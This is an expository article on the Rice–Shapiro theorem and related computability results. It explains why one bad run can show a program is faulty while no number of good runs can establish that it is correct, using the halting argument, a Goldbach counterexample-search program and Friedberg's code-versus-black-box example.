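# The Rice–Shapiro theorem: why program faults can be confirmed when correctness cannot

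## Background: what running a program can settle

The Rice–Shapiro theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can and cannot do. It concerns questions about how programs behave, such as whether a program ever crashes, gives the right answer on every input, or does the same job as another program. Roughly, an algorithm can confirm a fact of this kind only when finitely many of the program's inputs and outputs are enough to establish it. The result dates from the 1950s and is named after the logicians Henry Gordon Rice and Norman Shapiro.

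The best-known practical consequence of the Rice–Shapiro theorem is that one bad run is enough to show that a program is faulty, but no number of good runs can show that it is correct. Reading the code does not provide a general method for establishing correctness either.

### Programs and the functions they compute

In this report, a program is a finite text of instructions that takes a whole number as input and, if it stops, outputs a whole number. Numbers are enough because any document or picture on a computer is a string of bits, which can be read as a number. The machine has as much memory as the program needs.

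A program may run forever on some inputs. For example, a program can look for the square root of its input n by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is exactly n. It outputs 3 on input 9 but runs forever on input 10. Such a program computes a *partial function*, a rule that gives an output for some inputs and possibly none for others. A program that stops on every input is *total*. The square-root program becomes total if we add a line that makes it stop and output 0 as soon as the squares exceed n.

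Programs are finite texts, so one can list them all, shortest first and alphabetically within each length. Program e is the one at place e in the list, and logicians write φ_e (the Greek letter phi) for the partial function it computes. A machine given e can write out the program's text and run it, so a program can take another program as its input, as a compiler or a virus scanner does. Each of these functions appears infinitely often in the list, because adding a pointless instruction gives a program a new number without changing the function it computes.

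Running program e on various inputs for a finite time gives a finite table of input–output pairs, called a *finite subfunction* of φ_e. Inputs on which the program is still running have no entry. If the program has produced nothing on input 10 after a million steps, it may still produce an output at step 1,000,001.

### Confirmable, refutable, decidable

A property of programs is *decidable* if some algorithm, given any program's number, always stops with the correct yes or no. It is *confirmable* if some algorithm outputs yes for exactly the programs that have the property, though it may run forever on the others. (The standard terms are "semi-decidable" and "computably enumerable".) A property is *refutable* if its negation is confirmable. A property that is both confirmable and refutable is decidable, because if we alternate steps of the two algorithms, one of them must eventually output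 yes.

Alternation of this kind also works for infinitely many computations, where it is called *dovetailing*. Suppose we want to know whether a program stops on at least one input. If we run it on input 0 and wait for it to stop before trying input 1, we may wait forever. Instead, in round k, we run the program for k steps on each of the first k inputs. If it stops on input 7 after 1,000 steps, we find this out in round 1,000, after about 334 million steps in total if each round starts from scratch. This is wasteful, but no computation blocks any other, so the property "stops on at least one input" is confirmable.

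Halting shows that confirmable and decidable are different things, by an argument that descends from Alan Turing's work of 1936. The question is whether program e stops when its input is its own number, e. This is confirmable, because we can run the program and output yes if it stops. Suppose some algorithm C confirmed the opposite, outputting yes for exactly those e that run forever on input e. We could then write a program D that, on input e, runs C on e and stops exactly when C outputs yes. Let d be D's number. Then D stops on input d exactly when C outputs yes for d, which happens exactly when D runs forever on input d. This is a contradiction, so C does not exist and non-halting is not confirmable. Halting is therefore not decidable, since an algorithm that always gave the right answer would confirm both halting and non-halting.

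The same construction applies to a checker C that is only *sound*, meaning that whenever it outputs yes, the program really does run forever. C need not be *complete*, which would mean outputting yes for every program that runs forever. If D, built as before, stopped on d, C would have output yes for a program that stops, which soundness rules out. So D runs forever on d, and C never outputs yes for it. Every sound checker therefore misses at least one program that runs forever, and the construction identifies one. Anyone who trusts C to be sound now knows that D runs forever on d and can add D to the cleared list by hand, but the same construction then produces another program that the improved checker misses.

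| Question about a program | Confirmable? | Refutable? |
|---|---|---|
| Does it stop on input 5 within 1,000 steps? | yes | yes |
| Does it stop on input 5? | yes | no |
| Does it run forever on input 5? | no | yes |
| Does it stop on every input? | no | no |

The "no" entries for input 5 follow from the halting argument after a small change to the programs, and those in the last row follow from the Rice–Shapiro theorem. All of them depend on unlimited memory. A real computer that keeps running without new input must eventually repeat a state, which proves that it is in a loop. But the repeat may take too long to be useful, since even one kilobyte of memory allows 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits.

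A property is *behavioural* if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. "Outputs 0 on some input" is behavioural, but "contains an if-then-else statement" is not. Nor is "stops on input 5 within 1,000 steps", since a slower program can compute the same function. Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that the only decidable behavioural properties are the two trivial ones, which are the property every program has and the property no program has.

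### The Goldbach program

In 1742 the mathematician Christian Goldbach sent Leonhard Euler a conjecture that is now usually stated as "every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes." A short program can search for a counterexample.

```
n = 4
repeat forever:
    if no prime p up to n/2 leaves n − p prime:
        output n and stop        (the alarm)
    n = n + 2
```

Each round takes finite time. For 98, the program tries 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 without success before it finds 19 + 79. The program ignores its input, so it has only two possible behaviours. If the conjecture is false, it outputs the first exception on every input. If the conjecture is true, it computes the empty function, which has no outputs, as does a program that just repeats the same step forever.

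A program can test Goldbach's conjecture by checking each even number from 4 upward and raising an alarm if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. A single alarm would disprove the conjecture, and anybody could check the number that caused it. The alarm would be a *finite witness*, a finite record of runs that answers the question whatever the program does elsewhere. Running without an alarm for any number of steps does not settle the question. Tomás Oliveira e Silva, Siegfried Herzog and Silvio Pardi have checked every even number up to 4 × 10^18, about two quintillion numbers, without finding a counterexample, but the next even number could still be one.

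A program can search for a long time without finding anything and still stop. In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 upwards, at least half of the numbers up to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. A program that checked each n in turn for an exception would pass more than 900 million values before stopping at 906,150,257.

As of 5 December 2026, Goldbach's conjecture is still open. In September, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker statement, according to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The statement is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Primes qualify because they have one factor, and 8 and 12 qualify because they have three. Alexander Mangerel had proved the statement in 2024 only for sufficiently large even numbers, and only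 by assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the primes spread out. The new proof has neither limitation, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step, has verified it. So we know from a proof, without waiting, that an alarm program for the weaker statement will stay silent forever.

The generalized Riemann hypothesis has itself since been proved. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded on 20 November that Levent Alpöge had used an internal AI model to generate an enormous Lean proof of it. Nobody knows how to derive Goldbach's conjecture from the hypothesis.

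A direct attempt from the same month does not work. Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Binary Goldbach Conjecture*, count the ways of writing 2n as a sum of two odd primes and argue, by induction on n, that the count divided by n/ln² n tends to a nonzero constant. But a limit is a property of the whole infinite sequence, not of any single count, so the argument has no statement about each n to prove by induction. Even a sound proof of that limit would rule out exceptions to the conjecture only beyond some unspecified point.

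A proof checker's approval would also need some care. On 4 December Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, presented a deliberately misleading Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture that replaces exact equality with a truncated subtraction, in which 6 minus 20 counts as 0. The pair 3 and 3 then satisfies the statement for every even number from 6 upwards, and all six of the checking programs he used accepted the proof. As he points out, this is not evidence against Goldbach's conjecture. It does mean that when a headline reports a machine-checked proof, the formal statement is worth checking.

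Most number theorists probably agree with Euler, who called the conjecture "a completely certain theorem, although I cannot prove it" in a reply to Goldbach that Qazaqzeh and Rawashdeh quote. Their confidence rests on more than the program's long silence, since larger even numbers tend to have more ways of being written as a sum of two primes. Nobody has yet confirmed that the Goldbach program stays silent, though a proof could change that at any time. The claim that nobody ever could confirm it is far stronger, and no one has shown it. The halting argument supports neither claim. It shows that no single method can confirm the silence of every silent program, which doesn't rule out a proof about this one.

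For one fixed program the question is decidable, but in a useless sense, because one of the two algorithms "output yes" and "output no" gives the right answer and nobody knows which. Proving that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture would also show that it is true. If it were false, it would have an exception, and verifying that exception by simple arithmetic would disprove it.

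### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper observed in *Logik der Forschung* (1934), published in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, that no number of reports about particular swans can establish a universal statement such as "all swans are white", but a single report of a black swan contradicts it. He also noted that one white raven verifies the existential statement "there are white ravens", while no amount of searching refutes it. Goldbach's conjecture is a universal statement in this sense, and "the Goldbach program stops" is an existential one.

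Refutation is more clear-cut for the program than for the swans. A report of a black swan can be wrong because the light was bad or the bird was not a swan, and philosophers of science have argued at length over how conclusive refutations are in practice. If the program raises an alarm at some number N, we only need to check N.

The other difference is that a program's text fixes what the program will do on every input at every step, whereas a birdwatcher who has recorded a thousand white swans has no access to the rest. This seems at first to remove the asymmetry, and sometimes the text is enough. For example, a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction will clearly never stop.

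Popper's point was about what follows from observed cases, so it does not limit someone who can read the code, but computability theory does. In the halting argument, algorithm C received the program's number, which is equivalent to its complete text, and could do anything with it, including running the program, analysing its instructions, or searching through every proof in some formal system. The contradiction follows in every case, so the limit applies to all algorithms, including those that read the code.

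## The Rice–Shapiro theorem, 1953–1956

The halting argument settles only whether an algorithm can confirm that a program runs forever on its own number. A broader question is which behavioural properties an algorithm can confirm. Rice (1953) got most of the way to a complete answer in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. People usually cite the paper for its theorem about decidable properties, which comes from his dissertation, but it also contains a conjecture about confirmable properties that is the core of what became the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

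### Rice's key sets

Rice described a program by the set of numbers it outputs, ignoring which input produced which number. He then gave a recipe for constructing confirmable properties. It starts with a list of finite sets of numbers, which he called *key sets*. The test runs a program on all inputs by dovetailing, collects its outputs, and answers yes as soon as they include every number in one of the key sets. With the two key sets {3, 5} and {8}, the test confirms the property "outputs both 3 and 5, or outputs 8". With the infinite list {0}, {2}, {4} and so on, it confirms "outputs at least one even number".

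Rice suspected that this recipe is "as general as any procedure can be", and he conjectured that every confirmable property comes from a list of key sets. The conjecture was bold because it implies that access to a program's code never lets an algorithm confirm a property that it couldn't confirm by running the program and comparing its outputs with a list.

Rice proved a good part of this. He showed that a property cannot be confirmable if it holds only for programs with infinitely many different outputs. Given any computable list of programs with such a property, he constructed a program that outputs the same set of numbers as the first program on the list but differs from each program on the list on at least one input. This program has the property but is not on the list, so the list is incomplete. He also showed that if a confirmable property holds for a finite set of outputs, it holds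 for every larger set that contains the finite set and that a program can output.

Rice had not ruled out the possibility that an infinite set has the property although none of its finite subsets does. Ruling it out took about three more years.

### The statement

For programs that turn inputs into outputs, finite tables of input–output pairs replace key sets. Let P be a behavioural property, treated as the set of partial functions that have it. The Rice–Shapiro theorem is as follows.

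> The set {e : φ_e is in P} is confirmable if and only if there is a computable list of finite tables θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … such that a partial computable function f is in P exactly when some θ_n is part of f.

A table θ_n is part of f when f gives the listed output on every listed input. What f does on other inputs is irrelevant, so each θ_n is a finite witness for P. The list of tables may be infinite. It may also be empty, and then no function is in P. If it includes the table with no rows, every function is in P, because that table is part of every function.

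The program making the list must give each table as a whole. Suppose it could instead print a table row by row, without ever indicating that the table was finished. It could then print the row "0 → 0" if the Goldbach program ever stops, and no rows otherwise. To find out whether a program that runs forever on input 0 contains this table, we would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. Rice (1956), in *On completely recursively enumerable classes and their key arrays*, avoided this problem by requiring that we give each finite set "explicitly", with the number of its members as well as a way to list them. He also matched the finite sets one-to-one with the whole numbers, so that a single number specifies an entire set.

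### Why a confirmable property must have this form

Suppose that an algorithm V confirms P. We will show that P must have two features. If it lacked either one, we could use V to confirm that a program runs forever on its own number, and the halting argument has shown that no algorithm does that.

One of the features is *upward closure*. If f is in P, and g gives the same outputs as f wherever f has any, and perhaps further outputs elsewhere, then g is in P too. Suppose this failed for some f and g, with f in P and g not in P. For each number e we can write a program B_e, with the programs for f and g built into it:

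```
B_e, on input x:
    alternate between these two jobs, one step at a time:
        job 1: compute f(x); output the result and stop
        job 2: run program e on input e;
               if it stops, compute g(x), output the result and stop
```

If program e runs forever on input e, job 2 never starts computing g, so B_e computes f, which is in P. If program e stops on input e, both jobs can produce outputs, and it doesn't matter which finishes first, because g agrees with f wherever f has an output. B_e then computes g, which is not in P. So V, given the number of B_e, outputs yes exactly when program e runs forever on input e. Since writing out B_e is mechanical, V would give us a way to confirm non-halting.

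The property "never outputs 0" is a simple example. Let f be the empty function, which has the property, and let g output 0 on every input. B_e then runs program e on input e and outputs 0 if that run stops. Confirming that B_e never outputs 0 is the same as confirming that program e never stops on input e.

The other feature is the *finite-table condition*: if f is in P, then some finite subfunction of f is already in P. Suppose this failed for some f, so that f is in P but none of its finite subfunctions is. For each e we write another program:

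```
C_e, on input x:
    run program e on input e for x steps
    if it has stopped by then: loop forever
    otherwise: compute f(x) and output the result
```

If program e runs forever on input e, the check never detects that it has stopped, so C_e computes f, which is in P. If program e stops after exactly t steps, C_e can give outputs only on inputs smaller than t, so it computes a finite subfunction of f, which by assumption is not in P. So V outputs yes for C_e exactly when program e runs forever on input e, which gives the same contradiction as before.

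For example, let P be "stops on every input" and let f output 0 everywhere. If program e stops on input e after a million steps, C_e outputs 0 on every input from 0 to 999,999 and runs forever on all the others. A tester who tries only those first inputs sees nothing wrong. Reading the code doesn't help either. The tester can see the line that makes C_e loop, but whether it ever takes effect depends on whether program e stops on input e, which is the question we began with.

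### Building the list, and using it

With both features established, we can construct the list of tables from V. Each finite table is a finite text, so a machine can write them all out, one after another. For each table, it can write a program that looks up its input in the table, outputs the corresponding entry, and loops forever if there isn't one. The machine then runs V on all these lookup programs by dovetailing. Whenever V outputs yes for one, the machine adds its table to the list.

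This list does what the theorem requires. If f is in P, the finite-table condition gives a table that is part of f and is also in P. V eventually outputs yes for that table's lookup program, so the table goes on the list. Conversely, if some table on the list is part of f, that table is in P, so f is also in P by upward closure.

The proof of the other half of the theorem starts with the list and uses Rice's method again to build an algorithm that confirms P. In round k, the algorithm runs the given program for k steps on each of the first k inputs, and also spends k steps generating the list. It outputs yes if the program has produced every row of a table that has been completely generated. Suppose a table on the list has the rows 2 → 7 and 40 → 1 and takes 300 steps to generate. Suppose also that the program produces both rows, taking 5,000 steps on input 40 and fewer on input 2. The algorithm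 then outputs yes by round 5,000 at the latest. If no table on the list is part of the program's function, the algorithm runs forever, which a confirmer is allowed to do.

So V recognises the same programs as this simple procedure, however clever its analysis of code. The theorem does not address how long either takes. An algorithm that analyses the code may quickly determine that a program will output 7 on input 2, even if running the program would take a century.

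### Who completed the proof

John Myhill and John Shepherdson published a closely related result in 1955, about operations that take a program and return a number. The operation may use the program's code, but must give the same result for any two programs that compute the same function. Moschovakis explains their theorem in modern terms in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*. Any such operation can be carried out by a machine that has no access to the code and can only request the program's output on inputs of its choice, provided that the machine is *non-deterministic*. A non-deterministic machine may have several possible next steps, and it succeeds if some sequence of choices succeeds.

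Moschovakis gives an example of why the machine must be non-deterministic. Consider the operation that returns 1 if a program stops on input 0 or on input 1, and otherwise returns nothing. A machine that makes its requests in a fixed order might request the output on input 0 first and get stuck, even if the program stops on input 1. A non-deterministic machine can make either request. A machine with access to the program's code can compute the same operation by dovetailing, which means alternating between steps of the two runs.

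The Rice–Shapiro theorem for partial functions follows quite directly from this. A confirmer is an operation that returns 1 for some programs and nothing for the rest. When the machine returns 1, it has requested only finitely many outputs, which form a finite table. Any other program that produces the outputs in this table would supply the same replies, so the machine would return 1 for it too. We get the computable list of tables by generating every possible sequence of requests and replies that ends in 1.

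The theorem's name comes from two papers of 1956. Rice returned to his key sets in the paper that introduced the numbering of finite sets. He cited an unpublished manuscript by Robert McNaughton and an abstract by Myhill, so he was probably not the only one working on the problem. The other paper was *Degrees of computability* by Norman Shapiro, who had just finished a doctorate at Princeton under Alonzo Church. Later authors such as Hoyrup (2015), in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, credit the result to Shapiro (1956). Hoyrup states it in a form close to Myhill and Shepherdson's, that the properties an algorithm can confirm from a program's code are exactly those it can confirm from a black box that supplies the function's values. This result concerns programs that may run forever on some inputs; programs promised to stop on every input behave differently.

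The theorem's name and formulation vary. *The Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, calls it the "Extended Rice Theorem" and states it for partial functions. Korovina and Kudinov (2017), in *The Rice-Shapiro Theorem in Computable Topology*, state the classical version for sets and extend it to more general spaces, where the confirmable properties are the "effectively open" sets.

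### The silent program

Applying the theorem to the negation of P shows that P is refutable exactly when there is a computable list of forbidden tables such that f is in P exactly when f contains none of them. Each forbidden table is a finite record of a program's misbehaviour.

A program that runs forever on every input never outputs anything, so the only table it contains is the one with no rows. If that table is not on the forbidden list, this silent program has P. If the table is on the list, no program has P, because every program contains it. So the silent program has every refutable property that at least one program has.

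The same reasoning applies when only some of a program's outputs are removed. If f contains no forbidden table, neither does any part of f. A refutable property can therefore restrict what a program outputs, but it can never require the program to output anything.

Suppose a program reads an invoice and outputs the amount to pay. "Never pays more than the invoice amount" is refutable, because one overpayment refutes it, and the silent program satisfies it. "Pays every valid invoice in full" is not refutable, because a program that has left an invoice unpaid for a week may simply be slow, and no finite wait rules that out. In practice, people set a deadline. "Pays every valid invoice in full within a million steps" is refutable, and the silent program fails it on the first valid invoice. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a property with a deadline is not behavioural. Programs that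 act while they run, instead of giving one answer at the end, need a separate version of the theorem.

Every function extends the empty function, so by upward closure a confirmable property that holds for the silent program holds for every program. Rice gave this result in 1953, in the form that no nontrivial confirmable class contains the empty set. A property that some programs have and others lack is therefore not confirmable if the silent program has it, and not refutable if the silent program lacks it.

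Rice's theorem follows. The silent program either has a given property or lacks it, so a nontrivial behavioural property cannot be both confirmable and refutable, and is therefore undecidable. Rice's own derivation used the other extreme, the set of all whole numbers. Every nontrivial confirmable class contains that set, because that set includes every other set, but a class and its complement cannot both contain it. That argument works for sets of outputs but not for partial functions, because no function extends all the others. For example, one function may output 0 on input 5 and another may output 1.

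The proof relies on the step "the silent program either has the property or lacks it", but gives us no way to find out which case applies. Brossard (2026) points out in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* that the standard textbook proofs take this step too. His proof avoids it. Suppose one program has the property and another lacks it. For any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, we write two new programs that each start by searching for a whole-number solution. If the search succeeds, one goes on to behave like the program with the property, and the other like the program without it. If the equation has no solution, both search forever and so compute the same function. An algorithm that decided the property would therefore give different answers for the two new programs exactly when the equation has a solution. But no algorithm can tell in general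 whether such equations have solutions, which is the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem that Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. The proof checker Rocq has verified Brossard's argument, which takes this result as its starting point.

We can still prove things about a given program. Rice summed up his theorem by writing that there is no general method for getting any information about a set from a program that lists it, but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." For example, we can prove that the total version of the square-root program stops on every input, because the squares grow without limit.

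### Six properties classified

Many interesting properties are neither confirmable nor refutable, and logicians have a scale for how far from either they are. Stephen Kleene introduced it in 1943. It counts how many times a definition has to switch between "there is" and "for every" before it reaches something that a machine can simply check. A Σ1 property has the form "there is a finite record such that …", and these are exactly the confirmable properties. A Π1 property has the form "for every finite record, …", and these are exactly the refutable ones. A Σ2 property has the form "there is a number such that, for every other number, …", and a Π2 property the form "for every number there is another number such that …". (The letters are Greek capitals, sigma and pi.)

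Suppose a box could correctly tell us whether any given program stops on any given input. With it, we could confirm every Σ2 property and refute every Π2 property, but some properties at each level would remain undecidable.

| Property of a program | Confirmable? | Refutable? | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on input 0 | yes | no | Σ1 | Any table with an entry for input 0 is a witness; the silent program lacks the property |
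| Never outputs 0 | no | yes | Π1 | The forbidden tables are the rows x → 0; the silent program has the property |
| Whenever it stops, its answer passes a fixed decidable check | no | yes | Π1 | The forbidden tables are the rows that fail the check; the silent program has the property |
| Stops on every input | no | no | Π2 | No finite table is enough; the silent program lacks the property |
| Stops on only finitely many inputs | no | no | Σ2 | The silent program has the property; no finite table shows that it fails |
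| Computes the same function as a fixed program q | no | only if q is silent | Π1 if q is silent, otherwise Π2 | See below |

The third property is partial correctness. The check takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable, for example whether a list of numbers has come out in order with nothing lost. The table covers only checks that reject at least one input–output pair, since otherwise every program passes. The check must be decidable because, if acceptable answers could only be confirmed, we might never detect a wrong one. Each answer would need its own open-ended search, and "for every answer there is a confirmation" is a Π2 statement.

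"Stops on every input" is Π2 because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. With the imaginary box, we could refute it by checking inputs until we found one on which the program runs forever. Without the box, we can confirm that a program stops on any given finite set of inputs, but not that it stops on all inputs. Rice proved the corresponding result for sets, that we can confirm that a program outputs every number in a given finite set, but not in any infinite set. We can still confirm that a program violates an infinite list of prohibitions, provided we can list the forbidden tables, because it does so by producing one of them.

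*The Recursion Theorem* appears to contain a slip on this point. According to the notes, both the finite-table condition and upward closure prove that stopping on every input is not confirmable. Only the finite-table condition proves this. The property satisfies upward closure trivially, because a function with an output for every input cannot be extended. Upward closure does show that the property is not refutable, because its negation, "runs forever on some input", holds for the silent program but not for programs that extend it to every input.

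The property "stops on only finitely many inputs" is not refutable, even though the silent program has it and removing outputs from a program that has it never destroys it. To refute it, we would have to confirm that a program stops on infinitely many inputs, and no finite table is enough for that. The property is Σ2 because a program has it when there is some bound such that, for every input beyond the bound and every number of steps, the program has not stopped on that input within that many steps.

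The property in the last row of the table, "computes the same function as a fixed program q", is neither confirmable nor refutable, with one exception that summaries of the theorem often omit. If q is silent, the question is whether the given program never outputs anything, and a single output refutes that. The question about the Goldbach program is an example.

For every other q the usual classification is right. The property is not refutable, because q has it and the silent program doesn't. It isn't confirmable either. If q stops on infinitely many inputs, no finite part of its function is the whole function, which violates the finite-table condition. If q stops on only finitely many inputs, adding an output on another input gives a larger function that is no longer q's, which violates upward closure.

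When q stops on at least one input but only finitely many, the property of computing the same function as q is easier than the hardest Π2 properties. Suppose q outputs 7 on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. A program computes the same function if it outputs 7 on input 0, which we can confirm if true, and runs forever on every other input, which we can refute if false. In general, we can neither confirm nor refute the two conditions together. When q stops on infinitely many inputs, the question is as hard as whether a program stops on every input.

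People often have a trusted program q and want to know whether a new version does the same job. If q stops on every input, a weaker property is refutable, namely that whenever the new version gives an answer, it is the answer q gives. This is partial correctness with q as the check. One wrong answer refutes it, and anyone can verify the refutation by running q on the same input. The property also holds for some programs that don't do the same job as q, such as a version that runs forever on some inputs and matches q on the rest, or the silent program, which never answers.

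## Does the code reveal more than the runs? 1957–2015

An algorithm with *code access* receives a program's complete text. An algorithm with *black-box access* can only choose inputs and wait for outputs, although it may wait for several at once. Code access is at least as good, because an algorithm that has the text can run the program. The Rice–Shapiro theorem shows that code access is no better for confirming behavioural properties of partial functions.

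The proof of the Rice–Shapiro theorem depends on programs that run forever on some inputs. But people expect most software to stop, and some proposals for safe AI would permit only systems that are certain to halt. In the late 1950s logicians worked out how much a guarantee of halting helps.

### Programs that always stop

Suppose an algorithm receives a program together with a promise that the program stops on every input. If the promise is false, the algorithm may give any answer or none. It must give the same answer for any two programs that compute the same total function.

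Moschovakis (2014), in *Recursion and Computation*, gives an example of the freedom this allows. A test runs program e on the inputs from 0 to e and outputs yes once all these runs have stopped. Every total program passes. A program that stops only on inputs 0 to 99 passes if its number is below 100, and otherwise the test runs forever, so the result depends on which program for the function we pick. (As printed, the test also requires the outputs to be 0, which seems to be a slip, since many total programs would then fail.)

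The promise that a program is total makes some properties decidable. For example, we can decide whether its output on input 5 is even by running it. The inputs we need may vary from program to program. Suppose a program outputs n on input 0, and we want to know whether its output on input n is even. We run it on 0 and then on n, which can be arbitrarily large.

By the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem, every decidable property of total programs depends on finitely many values in this way. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield published it in 1957, and the Soviet mathematician Grigori Tseitin independently proved a more general version.

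> Suppose an algorithm D, given any total program, stops with yes or no, and gives the same answer for any two total programs that compute the same function. Then for every total computable function f there is a number k such that D gives the same answer for f and for every total computable function that agrees with f on all inputs below k.

It follows that no algorithm can decide whether a total program always outputs an even number. The function that always outputs 0 has this property. For any k, the function that outputs 1 on input k and 0 elsewhere lacks the property but agrees with the zero function on every input below k.

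A direct argument proves more. A program can, on input x, check the even numbers from 4 to 2x + 4 and output 1 if one of them is not the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. It stops on every input, and its outputs are all even exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Similarly, for every e, a total program can run program e on input e for x steps and output 1 if e stops within those steps, and 0 otherwise. Its outputs are all even exactly when program e never stops on input e. An algorithm that confirmed "always even" for total programs would therefore confirm non-halting, so the property is not confirmable, though one odd output refutes it. With small changes, the argument also covers "always gives the same output" and "computes the same function as a fixed total program q".

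### Why a decision depends on finitely many values

The proof of the theorem uses Kleene's second recursion theorem, published in 1938, which lets us write a program that can use its own complete text. The first example in Moschovakis's article on the recursion theorem is a machine that prints itself.

Suppose D outputs yes for f. (The argument for no is the same.) We write this program:

```
Y, on input x:
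    run D on Y itself for x steps
    if D has not output yes by then: output f(x)
    otherwise, let t be the number of steps D took:
        search for a function h that agrees with f
            on all inputs below t and for which D outputs no
        output h(x)
```

D must output yes for Y, because otherwise Y would compute f, and D outputs yes for f. Suppose D does so after t steps. If the search found a function h, Y would copy f on the inputs below t, where f and h agree, and h from t onwards. Y would then compute h, so D would output yes for one program for h and no for another. The search therefore never succeeds, and we can take k to be t.

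The search covers only functions that output 0 from some input onwards, because a machine can list those. This is enough because a similar self-referring program shows that if D output no for any total computable function that agrees with f below t, it would also output no for one on the list.

Y works rather like a car whose software keeps emissions low until the car has passed its test. D has to output yes while it has access only to f's values, so its answer must hold for every function that shares those values.

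Because t counts the steps of an actual run, we can compute k from a program for f. Moschovakis explains that a machine with only black-box access can therefore decide the property too. Tseitin's version also covers real numbers, represented by programs that output closer and closer approximations. If an algorithm can compute a function of every such number from its program, the function must be continuous, so no algorithm can decide from a program whether the number it approximates is exactly 0.

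### Friedberg's counterexample

Confirming turned out to be different. In 1958 Richard Friedberg found a property of total programs that an algorithm can confirm from code but not from runs. In a slightly simplified form, a total function f has Friedberg's property if one of these conditions holds:

- f outputs 0 on every input;
- f's first non-zero output is on some input n, and some program with a number below n gives the same outputs as f on inputs 0 to n.

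So f may output 0 for a long time and then something else, as long as a program early enough in the list does the same. The property is behavioural because the list of programs is fixed and the conditions depend only on f's outputs.

To confirm the property from code, we run program e on all inputs from 0 to e. If every output is 0, we answer yes. If the first non-zero output is on input n, we run the programs numbered below n on inputs 0 to n, by dovetailing, and answer yes if one of them gives the same outputs as e on those inputs.

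Answering yes after seeing only zeros is correct whether or not program e outputs something else on a later input n. If it does, n is larger than e, so program e itself has a number below n and gives the same outputs as f. The function therefore has the property.

Suppose an algorithm with black-box access could confirm the property. It would answer yes for the function that is always 0 after seeing finitely many outputs. Choose an n larger than every input it tried. Let g output 0 everywhere except on input n, where it outputs one more than the largest number that any program numbered below n outputs on n, or 1 if none of them stops. No program numbered below n computes g, so g lacks the property. But the algorithm gets the same zeros from g, so it wrongly answers yes.

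We may have no way of finding the value g(n), because we can't tell which of the earlier programs will eventually stop. A short program that computes g still exists, because g(n) is some number and the program can have that number written into it.

The example is consistent with the Rice–Shapiro theorem because the code-based test behaves well only on total programs. Among programs for the partial function that outputs 0 on inputs 0 to 99 and nothing elsewhere, the test would answer yes on those numbered below 100 and wait forever at input 100 on the rest.

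### What the code adds

Friedberg's test uses the program's text only to run the program and to read off its number e. In *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (2018, first presented at a conference in 2015), Hoyrup and Rojas proved that this is typical. Whatever an algorithm can confirm from a program's code, it can also confirm from black-box access to the function and any upper bound, however loose, on the function's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes it.

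Since the list of programs starts with the shortest, a bound on length gives a number b such that some program for the function is numbered b or lower. We can use b in place of e in Friedberg's test.

The general method is easiest to see in a case that Hoyrup treats separately, a programming language in which every program stops. One such language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Suppose V confirms some behavioural property of programs in this language. We have black-box access to a function f and know that one of the programs numbered 0 to b computes it. We do two jobs in parallel:

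- run the programs 0 to b on more and more inputs, and reject each one whose output differs from f's;
- run V on all of them, and accept each one for which V outputs yes.

We answer yes once we have accepted or rejected every program up to b.

Suppose b is 3 and the black box always outputs 0. Program 0 always outputs 0, program 1 outputs its own input, program 2 outputs 7 on input 50 and 0 elsewhere, and program 3 does the same as program 0 with longer code. We reject program 1 at input 1 and program 2 at input 50. Programs 0 and 3 match the box on every input, so we have to wait for V to accept both. V does so if f has the property, and otherwise we wait forever.

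In an ordinary language the list might also contain a program that outputs 0 on inputs 0 to 9 and runs forever on input 10. No output of f ever contradicts it, and V need not answer, because the program isn't total. Hoyrup and Rojas get round this with a self-referring program like Y. For total functions, the idea comes down to combining two programs, a and c:

```
H(a, c), on input x:
    run V on H(a, c) itself for x steps
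    if V has output yes by then: output what c outputs on x
    otherwise: output what a outputs on x
```

We search by dovetailing for a program a such that V outputs yes on H(a, c) for every c from 0 to b. Let T be the largest number of steps V takes on any of these H(a, c). If f agrees with a on all inputs below T, we answer yes.

This is safe because one of the programs c computes f. Combining a with this c gives a program that produces a's outputs on at most the first T inputs, where they equal f's, and then c's outputs, which are also f's. The combination therefore computes f, and V has output yes for it. The search also succeeds whenever f has the property, because a can be a program for f. If V never output yes for H(a, c), that combination would compute f, but V outputs yes for every program that computes f.

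### How far the bound goes

We can't recover the program from its runs and a bound, as Hoyrup and Rojas prove using sequences of 0s and 1s. For each number i, take the sequence that is all 0s if program i never stops on input i, and that switches from 0 to 1 after n places if the program stops after n steps. From i we can compute one bound that is high enough for both this sequence and the all-0 sequence.

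Suppose an algorithm could turn runs and a bound into a program. Given the all-0 sequence, it would output a program after reading some number u of places. If program i stopped on input i only after more than u steps, the algorithm would read the same u zeros from the other sequence and output the same program, which would now be wrong. So we could find out whether program i ever stops by running it for u steps, which is impossible in general. For such sequences, an algorithm can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on a correct program, but we can't tell when it has settled.

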